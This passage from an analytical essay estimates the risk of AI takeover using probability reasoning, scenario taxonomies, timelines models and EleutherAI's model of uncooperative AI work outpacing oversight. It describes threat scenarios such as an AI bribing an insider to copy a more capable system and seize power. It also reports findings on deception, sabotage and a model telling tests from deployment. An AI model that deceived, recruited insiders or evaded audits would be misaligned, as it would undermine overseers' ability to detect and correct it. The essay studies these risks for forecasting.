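Readers' first objection was that the 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 runs is 9.65%. One reader pointed out that the simulation gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6%.

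I think that objection succeeds.

When the size of a risk is uncertain, its overall probability is the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. If a coin has either a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads, and the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance of heads is 50%.

In MTAIR's model, widening the ranges around Carlsmith's figures lowered the median result from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly moved the mean. When steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however wide the ranges are. In the six-step example with separate coin tosses, the median risk is only 0.07%, but the mean, which is the probability of disaster, is still 1.6%. The median also depends on how the argument is worded. If it instead lists six things that must go right for survival, wider ranges push the median towards disaster. The low end of the spread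 does matter in the case of aliens, because the question there is how often the number of civilisations comes out below one.

Another objection was that Froolow's simulation mixes answers from people with different views of the world. Multiplying each respondent's own answers and then averaging gives 17.3%, compared with the simulation's 9.65%. Froolow accepted that correlation could be lowering the result by about half, but didn't think this invalidated the argument. The 1.6% was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising to about 7% when Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question.

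Froolow cared less about the average than about the spread. If the world is either quite safe or very dangerous, finding out which could be very useful, and a plan designed for a medium risk may suit neither case. The most informative survey question was whether people could stop a misbehaving AI system. Non-experts put the chance at roughly even, and self-described experts put it at about one in four. This seems a more useful result than the 1.6%, although a spread of opinions among 42 forum readers isn't the same as a spread of possible levels of risk.

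### Scenarios as raw material

A simulation can vary only the factors its author put into the diagram. Writing a scenario can help find missing factors, because the writer has to decide who acts, in what order, and why nobody stops them.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, forecasts a few years of AI development in detail. It reaches a decision point near the end of 2027, after which humanity may or may not go extinct. A modeller could include a variable for whether people stop using their most capable system when they find signs that it is misaligned. The engineer's diagram has no such variable because she gave each company a fixed chance of failing and didn't consider how its managers would respond to a warning.

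*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways that AI could lead to the killing of nearly everyone into five categories, based on whether anybody intended to kill and, if so, who. Each category has a story. The last column below adds a variable that a modeller might draw from each.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | A variable to add |
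|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over most work and politics; solar panels replace farms, and people starve | Whether humans keep political power once the economy no longer needs them |
| States | Drone fleets retaliate automatically, and leaders can't reverse the escalation | How much of their military decision-making governments automate |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff | Whether companies can build armed forces of their own |
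| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works | How well simulation can replace practice |
| AI systems | An AI system bribes an employee to copy a more capable one; together they seize power and later exterminate people | How easily AI systems can recruit human helpers |

A forecaster who thinks only of rogue systems would probably miss the first story, in which robots gain most of their power by working, trading and winning elections.

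A scenario can fit several categories, so Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the first one that matches. A forecaster can then add the five probabilities without counting anything twice. If a government and an AI system both intended to kill, the case counts under states, so the figure for AI systems will be smaller than some readers expect. The categories leave out extinction through falling birth rates and any takeover that most people survive, so the engineer can't use the sum of the five as her probability of takeover.

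The stories are much less probable than the categories. In the last one, a robot delivers a bag of cash to an impressionable employee who is slightly afraid of it. These details make the story easier to picture, which invites the conjunction fallacy. If each detail has an 80% chance given the ones before it, a story with five details has a 33% chance and a story with ten has an 11% chance. A modeller should therefore keep "an AI system gets help from an insider" and discard the bag of cash. Finding the robot courier ridiculous or gripping isn't evidence about whether AI systems could or will recruit insiders.

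*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that different people write the scenarios and estimate their risks. The proposal is based on an exercise from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, given the street corner, the time, the wind and the amount of radioactive caesium. For AI, one team would write a similarly detailed scenario, and experienced underwriters would estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it happened. An agency would publish the results, and the team would then write another scenario, so that each round would cover some possible disasters nobody had imagined before.

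Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the two groups independent. This seems wise, since someone who has spent a month making a story coherent may struggle to give it a probability as low as one in 10,000. They also want each scenario to include an earlier action that would have prevented the catastrophe if someone had chosen differently, which gives a modeller a causal link to draw. A weakness of their Atlanta example is that a bomb at that corner at 11:00 on that Tuesday had practically no chance of happening. Precise details help insurers calculate losses, but to estimate a useful probability they would need to know which details can vary.

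### Forgotten branches and overcounted pieces

A causal diagram will leave something out, however many scenarios the modeller reads. Modellers usually add a branch for "everything else", but people are bad at estimating its probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group of experienced mechanics saw the full version, which had seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with a version that lacked three of these branches.

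If the missing branches would have accounted for 40 of the 100 cars, "all other problems" should have grown by 40. But people were quite insensitive to what the researchers had removed. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for why the probability doesn't fully transfer to "all other problems". They mainly blame availability, meaning that people judge by the causes that come to mind, and a diagram brings to mind the causes it shows. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to made the problem worse.

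Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for routes outside his six steps, and the engineer added 2 points to her first chain. Both additions are estimates of this kind, and both are probably too low for the routes they cover, unless Carlsmith and the engineer had already corrected for the effect.

Listing every route separately creates the opposite problem. In *Fault Trees*, a branch seemed more important to people when the researchers split it in two, although adding more detail to the diagram had only small effects. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people give a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to one from "natural causes". Describing the alternative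 in more detail has the reverse effect, so listing ways humans might keep control should lower a person's estimate of takeover.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether estimates add up to more than 100% because people take the mention of a possibility, such as cancer, as a hint that it is common. They asked people to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of the person's own phone number. The digit gave no hint about how common that number of children is, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The excess tends to be smaller when people estimate frequencies, which is a reason to ask "in how many of 100 such worlds?" instead of "how probable is it?".

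The engineer tries both approaches on the routes to takeover that her diagram omits, such as a gradual handover of power or a war between automated armies. When she considers them as a group, she estimates that they add 3 percentage points to her risk. When she goes through them one by one, her estimates add up to 8. The first figure is probably too low and the second too high, so she settles on 5, which brings her overall estimate to about 25%.

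## Estimating how fast AI would transform the world

The engineer's diagram, which she used to estimate about 25%, has no variable for the speed of AI progress. Speed affects both whether sufficiently capable AI will exist before 2037 and how much time people have to correct its faults.

Suppose developers take three months to notice that a system is deceiving them, and six more to learn how to prevent it. If AI capability doubles once a year, the systems in use when the fix is ready will be about 1.7 times as capable as the deceptive one, and the fix will probably still work. If capability doubles every month, they will be 512 times as capable, and the fix may not work on them.

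AI can help with the checking, but only while people can still catch and fix faults in the systems that provide the help. EleutherAI, a research group, describes oversight as a race in which people need AI assistance to keep up. If they fall too far behind, they lose the assistance they need to catch up.

Intuition is a poor guide to how fast AI would transform the world. Most people extrapolate from the past year or two, which works while the process behind the progress stays the same. That process is changing, because AI now does part of the research that improves AI. This feedback could make progress accelerate sharply or peter out, depending on a quantity nobody has measured well.

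### Alexander's dates

In *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He then estimates how long several further developments would take from that starting point.

| Time from that AI until… | 25% chance it is less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
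|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | – |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century's technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans would have no plausible chance of stopping AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

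The first row is the lag between capable AI and its wide use. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. Alexander expects AI to spread faster because it can do much of its own installation and staff training, though regulation could slow it. His median estimate for this lag is ten years, longer than his four-year median for AI to surpass the best humans. So anyone who waits for mass unemployment before worrying about superhuman AI would probably wait too long.

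These figures give a rough answer to the engineer's question. There is a 25% chance that the first milestone comes by 2027, which would leave about nine years before her deadline and a little under a 50% chance of passing the point in the last row by then. There is another 25% chance that it comes between 2028 and 2034, which would leave two to nine years and an average chance of perhaps a third. Later arrivals add almost nothing, so the total chance of passing that point before her deadline is about 20%. Alexander puts a 20% chance on the first AI systems past that point wanting to eliminate humanity, given how much companies currently do about safety, which makes the risk about 4%. If companies had only normal corporate incentives, he would say 50%, and the risk would be 10%.

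This calculation treats the date of arrival and the length of the later gaps as independent. Alexander expects early arrival and short gaps for the same reason, which is that AI might speed up its own improvement. If the two tend to go together, the 20% is too low. He calls self-improvement "one of the biggest blank spots in my model" and doubts that anyone else knows how fast it will go.

### When better AI does better research

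A simple formula shows what this gap depends on. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality is how much useful work AI can do on a fixed stock of computer chips, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

Each doubling of quality requires researchers to multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*), so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the previous doubling. If humans did this work at a constant rate, each doubling would take longer than the last, for any value of *r*.

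Now suppose AI does all the research and the effort it puts in each month is proportional to its quality. After each doubling, the work gets done twice as fast. The time for the next doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows, even though the AI doing the research keeps getting better. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

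| *r* | Each doubling takes | Next three doublings | Ten doublings, a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months | 20 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 6, 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 8.1, 10.9 and 14.6 months | 27 years |

With *r* = 2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would take only 3.4 times as long as the first, or about 20 months. Nothing can double forever, so the formula must fail before then, but a thousandfold gain might come first. With *r* = 0.7, the same gain would take a working lifetime. Rejecting either outcome as absurd therefore implies a view about the value of *r*.

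Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this possibility, which they call a software intelligence explosion, in a 2025 report. They compared how fast research inputs had grown with how much more efficient AI software had become, and concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. Davidson and Tom Houlden then modeled how fast and how large such an explosion might be.

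Measuring *r* is hard because the result depends on what counts as effort. Suppose software quality doubles every year, research staff double every two years, and the computing power for experiments doubles every six months. Then *r* is 2 if effort means staff, which implies an explosion, but 0.5 if it means computing power, which implies a slowdown.

Computing power also limits research done entirely by AI. A million AI researchers who share a fixed stock of chips can think of more experiments than they can run. Suppose doubling the AI workforce raises useful research effort by only 41% (a factor of 2^0.5), because experiments have to wait for chips. The time factor becomes 2^(1/*r*) / 2^0.5. If *r* = 2, this equals 1 and the acceleration disappears.

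Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that some software improvements may help only in larger training runs. It may therefore be hard to improve software quickly without also expanding the computing power for training, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. But some earlier analyses also underestimated how fast software had been improving, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely. Epoch AI can't say which effect is larger, and describes the evidence that computing power limits software progress as shaky.

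The formula leaves out other factors that could make progress faster or slower. Progress could be faster if AI also designs and builds hardware. It could be slower if data runs short, software nears a limit on how good it can become, or governments or companies decide to slow down. The formula also applies only once AI does all the research, so it doesn't estimate when that will happen.

### A model with 33 inputs

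The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is meant to cover the whole path to superintelligence. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads and which also includes Lifland. In the first stage, AI automates all of a company's coding. In the second, it improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, human researchers are obsolete and AI improves itself towards superintelligence. The model defines an AI as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

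The group estimates the date of the first stage by extrapolating measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled people, then finds the longest tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, such as 80%. This length is the system's time horizon. If it keeps doubling at a known pace, a forecaster can calculate when it will reach a month or a year.

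The modellers acknowledge that only some of the inputs have data behind them and the rest are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|
| Growth of time horizons so far | METR's measurements |
| Future growth in computing power and staff | Projections, which assume that growth slows |
| How fast AI improves at research taste | Analogy with how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures |
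| Whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last | A theoretical argument, which users can reject |
| The time horizon that amounts to full coding automation | A guess |

Kokotajlo asks whether a one-month time horizon at 80% success would be enough for full coding automation, or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years. Even excellent measurements of the horizon can leave the date of automation uncertain if nobody knows how long a horizon is needed.

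With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, the simulations gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model omits AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy. But he moved the median date for automated coding later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. These adjustments are also intuitive estimates, but other people can see their size and dispute them.

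The modellers also calculated how doubling times would change after full automation if only research taste improved. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the model behind the AI 2027 scenario, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the simple formula above, these rates correspond to an *r* of about 0.8 and about 2, respectively. The match is loose because these are doublings in how much AI speeds up research, not in software quality. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the newer simulations. In the rest, growth in computing power could still lead to superintelligence, but more slowly.

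Simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived early also tended to have fast progress. Among the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings that shrank faster than in the AI 2027 model, compared with 17% of all runs. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real. If full automation comes late, companies will already have vast amounts of computing power, and AI might improve very quickly once it can use it.

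A much smaller model gives broadly similar dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight inputs instead of 33. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations AI research produces 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035. This agreement makes it less likely that the larger model's dates result from a quirk of its complexity, but both models could still be wrong if they extrapolate a trend that is about to break.

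### titotal's critique and the revisions

In June 2025, the blogger titotal criticized the AI 2027 timelines model in detail. One of the main objections was to its "superexponential" option, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. titotal argued that past data gave little support for such a curve, and that it makes the model predict an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today.

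For example, suppose the time horizon first doubles in five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 50 months, and a target ten doublings away is 33 months off. If today's time horizon were 4,096 times shorter, the target would be twelve doublings further away. That would delay it by 60 months if every doubling took five months, but by only about 12 months on the superexponential curve.

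Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to fix several mistakes and paid titotal a bounty for finding them, but they still considered superhuman coding AI by 2027 a serious possibility. Their newer model keeps the superexponential curve as an option that users can turn off. They argue that AI will eventually outperform humans at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must at some point become infinite. This seems a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but a weak reason to think it already has. When Kokotajlo replaced the curve with a steady exponential in December 2025, his date for automated coding moved five years later, to 2034.

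The AI Futures Project's newer model also corrected errors that the group has disclosed. With Lifland's median inputs, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes about two of those five years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up progress before it can do all the coding. It attributes about one year each to new values for various inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power in experiments.

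Part of the two-year shift in the forecast came from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find, so a one-off doubling of research effort gives a burst of progress that gradually wears off. In the old model, however, AI that permanently doubled the speed of research would permanently double the rate of progress. A bug in how the model filled in the years before full automation exaggerated the speed-up further. The forecast moved mainly because the modellers changed their model, and secondarily because of news about AI.

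In 2026, news about AI progress had more effect on forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had already found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

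In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons and added two other methods. One extrapolates AI revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. It estimates how quickly the gain over normal speed doubles. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. After three doublings the gain is 4, so engineers are five times as fast.

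In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now expected AI to match the best human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029.

### METR's evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* caused the jump. Four researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). On a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5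 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration. It thought AI probably accounted for most of it, though other causes played a large part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues took METR's guess of about 80% for AI's share and calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7 (2^0.8), which they reckoned was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

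Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This needn't contradict a doubling in the company's overall pace. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. People also judge their own productivity badly, and METR found the polls hard to interpret.

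Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic of intelligence explosions complains that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and finds the situation alarming, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

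The doubling measures how much faster research at Anthropic went in one year, when people still directed the work and the company was also adding computing power. Even if it is exactly right, it doesn't give a value for *r*. Whether the next improvement will arrive sooner depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much the work depends on experiments. METR's most relevant finding for an explosion is that it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it warned that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times with new information.

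Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. His evidence is data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade.

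This is a serious objection to forecasts that AI will soon run research alone, because choosing a research direction is among the least clear-cut kinds of work. It is a weaker objection to METR's main finding, because METR heard that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, which it can do even if it often fails at long tasks by itself. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published as much detail as OpenAI. So progress may have doubled at one company even if full automation is further off than the time horizons suggest.

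Mowshowitz accepts the acceleration but expects less of it than the AI Futures Project does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He points out that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically, which is also why forecasters who share most of their evidence can disagree by years.

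### Combining speed with risk

A forecaster who can't settle on one speed can weight the risks in a fast and a slow world by their probabilities, as she would for a race between developers and a slowdown. Suppose a fast world is one in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. Lifland's adjusted figure for that in December 2025 was 30%. If the risk of takeover is 10% in the fast world and 2% in the slow one, the overall risk is

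0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 3% + 1.4% = 4.4%.

The fast world is the less likely of the two but contributes more than two-thirds of the risk. Doubling its probability to 60% would raise the total risk to 6.8%, while doubling the risk within it to 20% would raise the total to 7.4%. So in this example, studying what would happen in a fast world is about as useful as studying how likely one is.

The 30% could come from a model or from a panel's forecasts of slow and rapid progress, but the 10% and the 2% need separate arguments. A slow world is riskier in some ways, because it gives many careless developers more time to build dangerous systems and people more time to hand over power gradually. Someone who thinks gradual handover is the main danger might expect the slow world to be riskier overall.

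The engineer adds speed to her diagram, with an arrow to "how hard control is". She starts with a 40% chance of a fast world, and puts the chance that control is hard at 40% in a fast world and 15% in a slow one. The average chance that control is hard is still 25%, so her overall estimate doesn't change. If the AI exists, the chance that at least one of the five companies fails is now 41% in a fast world and 21% in a slow one, so she can update her estimate when she gets news about speed.

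After reading about METR's assessment, she raises her probability of sufficiently capable AI before 2037 from 70% to 85%. She would put a fast world at 65% if nobody slowed down on purpose. The AI Futures Project's November forecast has the same condition, but her question doesn't, so she has to account for a slowdown. She gives a 25% chance to a deliberate slowdown that would prevent a fast world, so her probability of a fast world is 0.75 × 65%, or 49%. The risk from the five companies rises from 20% to 26%, and adding the 5 points for other routes brings her estimate to 31%. About three-quarters of the increase comes from AI arriving sooner, and the rest from the greater chance that it then improves too fast for people to correct its faults.

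## Simulating the contest for control of AI

Control of AI may get harder or easier over time, depending on whether the AI systems that help build their successors help developers find faults or pass on their own faults. The engineer's diagram leaves out this feedback because it treats control as either hard or easy throughout. EleutherAI published a model of the feedback in 2026. Its main author, David Johnston, knew of no earlier attempt to quantify the race between AI misbehaviour and the people and systems overseeing it. He designed the model's structure and weighed the evidence, and AI systems did most of the derivations and coding.

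The model tracks only how the share of AI-building work that is uncooperative changes as AI grows more capable. It doesn't produce a probability of takeover.

### Leaks, spread and repairs

Johnston calls work uncooperative if it meets two conditions. A thorough later audit of the same system would flag it as misbehaviour, and it tends to produce successors that misbehave too. He counts by task, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks does 5% uncooperative work. Four processes change the share:

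- **Leakage.** Humans and cooperative AI systems produce some uncooperative AI by accident, for example because training had effects that nobody foresaw.
- **Self-propagation.** Uncooperative work produces more uncooperative work. A value of 1 means it reproduces as effectively as cooperative work.
- **Detection and repair.** Humans and cooperative AI find some of the misbehaviour and fix some of what they find. The fixes stop that fraction of uncooperative work, whether it leaked in or came from earlier systems.
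- **Loss of visibility.** AI becomes harder to check as it takes on larger and more complicated jobs, and uncooperative work makes this worse.

Leakage is like infected travellers bringing a disease into a country, self-propagation is like local spread, and repair is like vaccination. As long as nearly every case comes from abroad, the number of cases rises and falls with the number of infected travellers. Once local spread matters, a small change in how fast the disease spreads can determine whether the outbreak stays small.

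The model measures time by the growth of AI labour. One unit of time passes whenever AI labour grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, which takes around seven months at Johnston's central guess of one doubling every five months. He doesn't need to forecast the pace of AI progress, because he assumes that faster progress speeds up cooperative work, uncooperative work and repairs by the same factor, which then cancels out of the equations.

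### One step of the equation

These are the central starting values, with simpler symbols than the original's:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% |
| *h* | Human labour divided by AI labour | 5 |
| *k* | Leakage from human and cooperative AI work | 6.2% |
| *p* | Self-propagation | 1 |
| *c* | Coverage: the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed | 28% |
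| *d* | Share of the stopped work that goes to waste instead of becoming cooperative | 70% |
| *t* | Turnover: how quickly new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |

The new uncooperative work, before any repairs, is leakage plus self-propagation:

*G* = *k*(1 − *u* + *h*) + *pu* = 0.062 × 5.95 + 0.05 = 0.419

Repairs stop 28% of it, which leaves

*U* = (1 − *c*)*G* = 0.72 × 0.419 = 0.302

The total of all new work, minus what goes to waste, is

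*N* = 1 − *u* + *h* + *pu* − *dcG* = 6 − 0.082 = 5.918

So 5.1% of new work is uncooperative. The overall share moves towards that figure at a rate of

*t*(*U*/*N* − *u*) = 1.75 × (5.1% − 5%) ≈ 0.2 percentage points per unit of time.

The share hardly moves at first because Johnston assumed that it is roughly in balance today and worked out how much leakage that would require.

Now suppose AI labour has grown so much that human work is negligible, so *h* is 0 and nothing else has changed. *G* falls to 0.062 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.109, and repairs reduce this to 0.078. But total new work falls much further, to 0.979, so 8% of new work is now uncooperative. The uncooperative share rises by about 5 percentage points per unit, roughly thirty times as fast as in the first calculation. Self-propagation matters much more here because there is no longer a large amount of mostly cooperative human work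 to dilute what the uncooperative systems pass on.

### The central path

Coverage also changes, falling from 28% to about 19% as the growing uncooperative share makes misbehaviour harder to see. The uncooperative share then settles near 25%. If developers went on finding and fixing 28% of misbehaviour, it would level off at about 16%.

| AI labour compared with human labour | Time from the start, at one doubling every five months | Uncooperative share |
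|---|---|---|
| One fifth | – | 5% |
| Equal | 1 year | 6% |
| 10 times | 2.4 years | 10% |
| Thousands of times | Over 6 years | 20% |
| Long run | – | 25% |

Johnston treats anything above 10% as high-risk, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. The central path crosses it about 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour, the point at which AI doubles the speed of AI development. Nothing special happens at that point in the model, and there is no moment when control passes from people to AI. If the model is roughly right, making AI safe once, just before handing over the work, won't be enough.

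The result is very sensitive to self-propagation. If uncooperative work reproduces 3% more effectively than cooperative work, the uncooperative share of AI labour settles near 35%. At 4%, it keeps rising until virtually all AI labour is uncooperative, which Johnston calls takeover.

The 3–4% threshold is less alarming than it sounds. It shows how finely balanced the equations are, but it is of little use for predicting the next decade. With an advantage of only 4%, the share would need more than a hundred doublings of AI labour to climb from 30% to 70%, and no physical economy could grow that much. A 20% advantage is a more realistic worry, because the share would then rise from 30% to 50% in about five doublings, or two years at the central rate.

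Halving the leakage from AI work cuts the long-run uncooperative share from 25% to just under 10%. The share falls by more than half because a smaller uncooperative share leaves more misbehaviour visible, so developers fix more of it. EleutherAI found that developers could get the same result by either putting about three times as much effort into monitoring or fixing known problems about six times as fast. Faster fixing alone cannot push the share below about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found. Reducing the initial share or making human developers more careful only delays the rise, because the long-run level depends on what AI does once human work is a small part of the total.

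### Data, proxies and theory

The inputs vary a lot in how much evidence supports them.

| Input | Central value | Basis | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that developers observe | 2.5% of tasks | Tests and monitoring at Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Data |
| Speed of repairs | Known misbehaviour halves in four months | Falling audit scores in five of Anthropic's system cards | Data |
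| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Revenue growth suggests 7 months, and computing power combined with better algorithms suggests 3 to 4 | Data on related quantities |
| How much AI speeds up developers at the start | 20% | Anthropic staff reported 50%, and Johnston guessed a discount | Weak proxy |
| Share of misbehaviour that developers find | 50% | Monitoring experiments that caught 30% to 90%, and how often organisations detect their own security breaches | Weak proxy |
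| Leakage | 6.2% | Worked backwards from other inputs, assuming balance today and equal leakage from humans and AI | Mostly assumption |
| Advantage of hiding over finding | 2 to 1 | A judgement about how much effort each side would make | Theory |
| Self-propagation | 1 | The argument that each side can copy the other's successful strategies | Theory |

Leakage and self-propagation, the two inputs that matter most, are among the least well supported. Johnston has no strong reason to reject a ratio of 10 for the advantage of hiding over finding.

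Even the best-supported inputs measure something different from what the model needs. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic. OpenAI's definition of deception includes inventing citations and sounding more confident in an answer than the system's reasoning justified. Such faults don't obviously make the next system worse.

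The Google DeepMind figure comes from *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), which put Gemini models through 17 simulated scenarios that gave them incentives to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of runs, often because they were overeager to reach a goal or play a role. When the researchers made the scenarios more realistic and removed the nudges, the rate tended to fall close to zero.

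Johnston takes 2.5% from these sources and divides it by 50%, the share of misbehaviour he thinks developers find, to get the 5% starting share. He then treats all of it as self-propagating. He agrees that most of today's misbehaviour isn't, but expects this to change and uses today's rate as a crude stand-in for the future one. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the long-run share would be about 1.5% instead of 25%. So the central result depends less on the measured rate than on a guess about how future systems will misbehave.

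The pace of AI progress also matters through the speed of repairs. If AI labour doubled every three months instead of five, but halving known misbehaviour still took four calendar months, coverage would start at 21% instead of 28%. With the other inputs unchanged, the uncooperative share would slowly climb towards 100%. Speed cancels out only if AI accelerates repairs as much as everything else. Someone who thinks repairs will have to wait for human decisions should therefore keep the engineer's arrow from speed to control.

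### One prediction that Johnston could check

The model implies that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same AI system, because detection improves while the system stays fixed. Johnston checked this against Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. They include scores from Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another in conversation and further models to rate the tested model's behaviour. He found that an individual model's score for misaligned behaviour tended to rise from one card to the next.

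This is modest support, because Johnston had to read the scores off bar charts, and both the tool and the models that did the rating changed with each card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, averages the scores of three rating models from different companies across 346 starting scenarios. A harsher panel would give an unchanged system higher scores even if the panel detected nothing new. One reader asked Johnston whether newer detectors might also raise more false alarms. He replied that he had assumed they didn't, and suggested comparing the old and new detectors' verdicts case by case.

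Almost any theory in which auditing improves leads to the same prediction, so the check can't distinguish a 25% chance of takeover from a 2% chance.

Other predictions would be better tests. Repeated audits of an old AI system should eventually stop finding new misbehaviour, provided they test it on the sort of work it did at the time. Johnston saw no sign of this yet, but his data covered only a few recent generations of Claude. If developers change nothing, observed misbehaviour should also start to rise as AI takes over more of the work, for the reason the *h* = 0 calculation shows. He expects that rise to come with evidence of misbehaviour passing from one AI system to another. A rise without such evidence would suggest that leakage was increasing instead, which the model doesn't allow for.

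Test results may also differ from behaviour in real use. The UK AI Security Institute told Anthropic that Opus 4.8 could reliably distinguish the institute's tests from real deployment data when asked.

### An early-warning system

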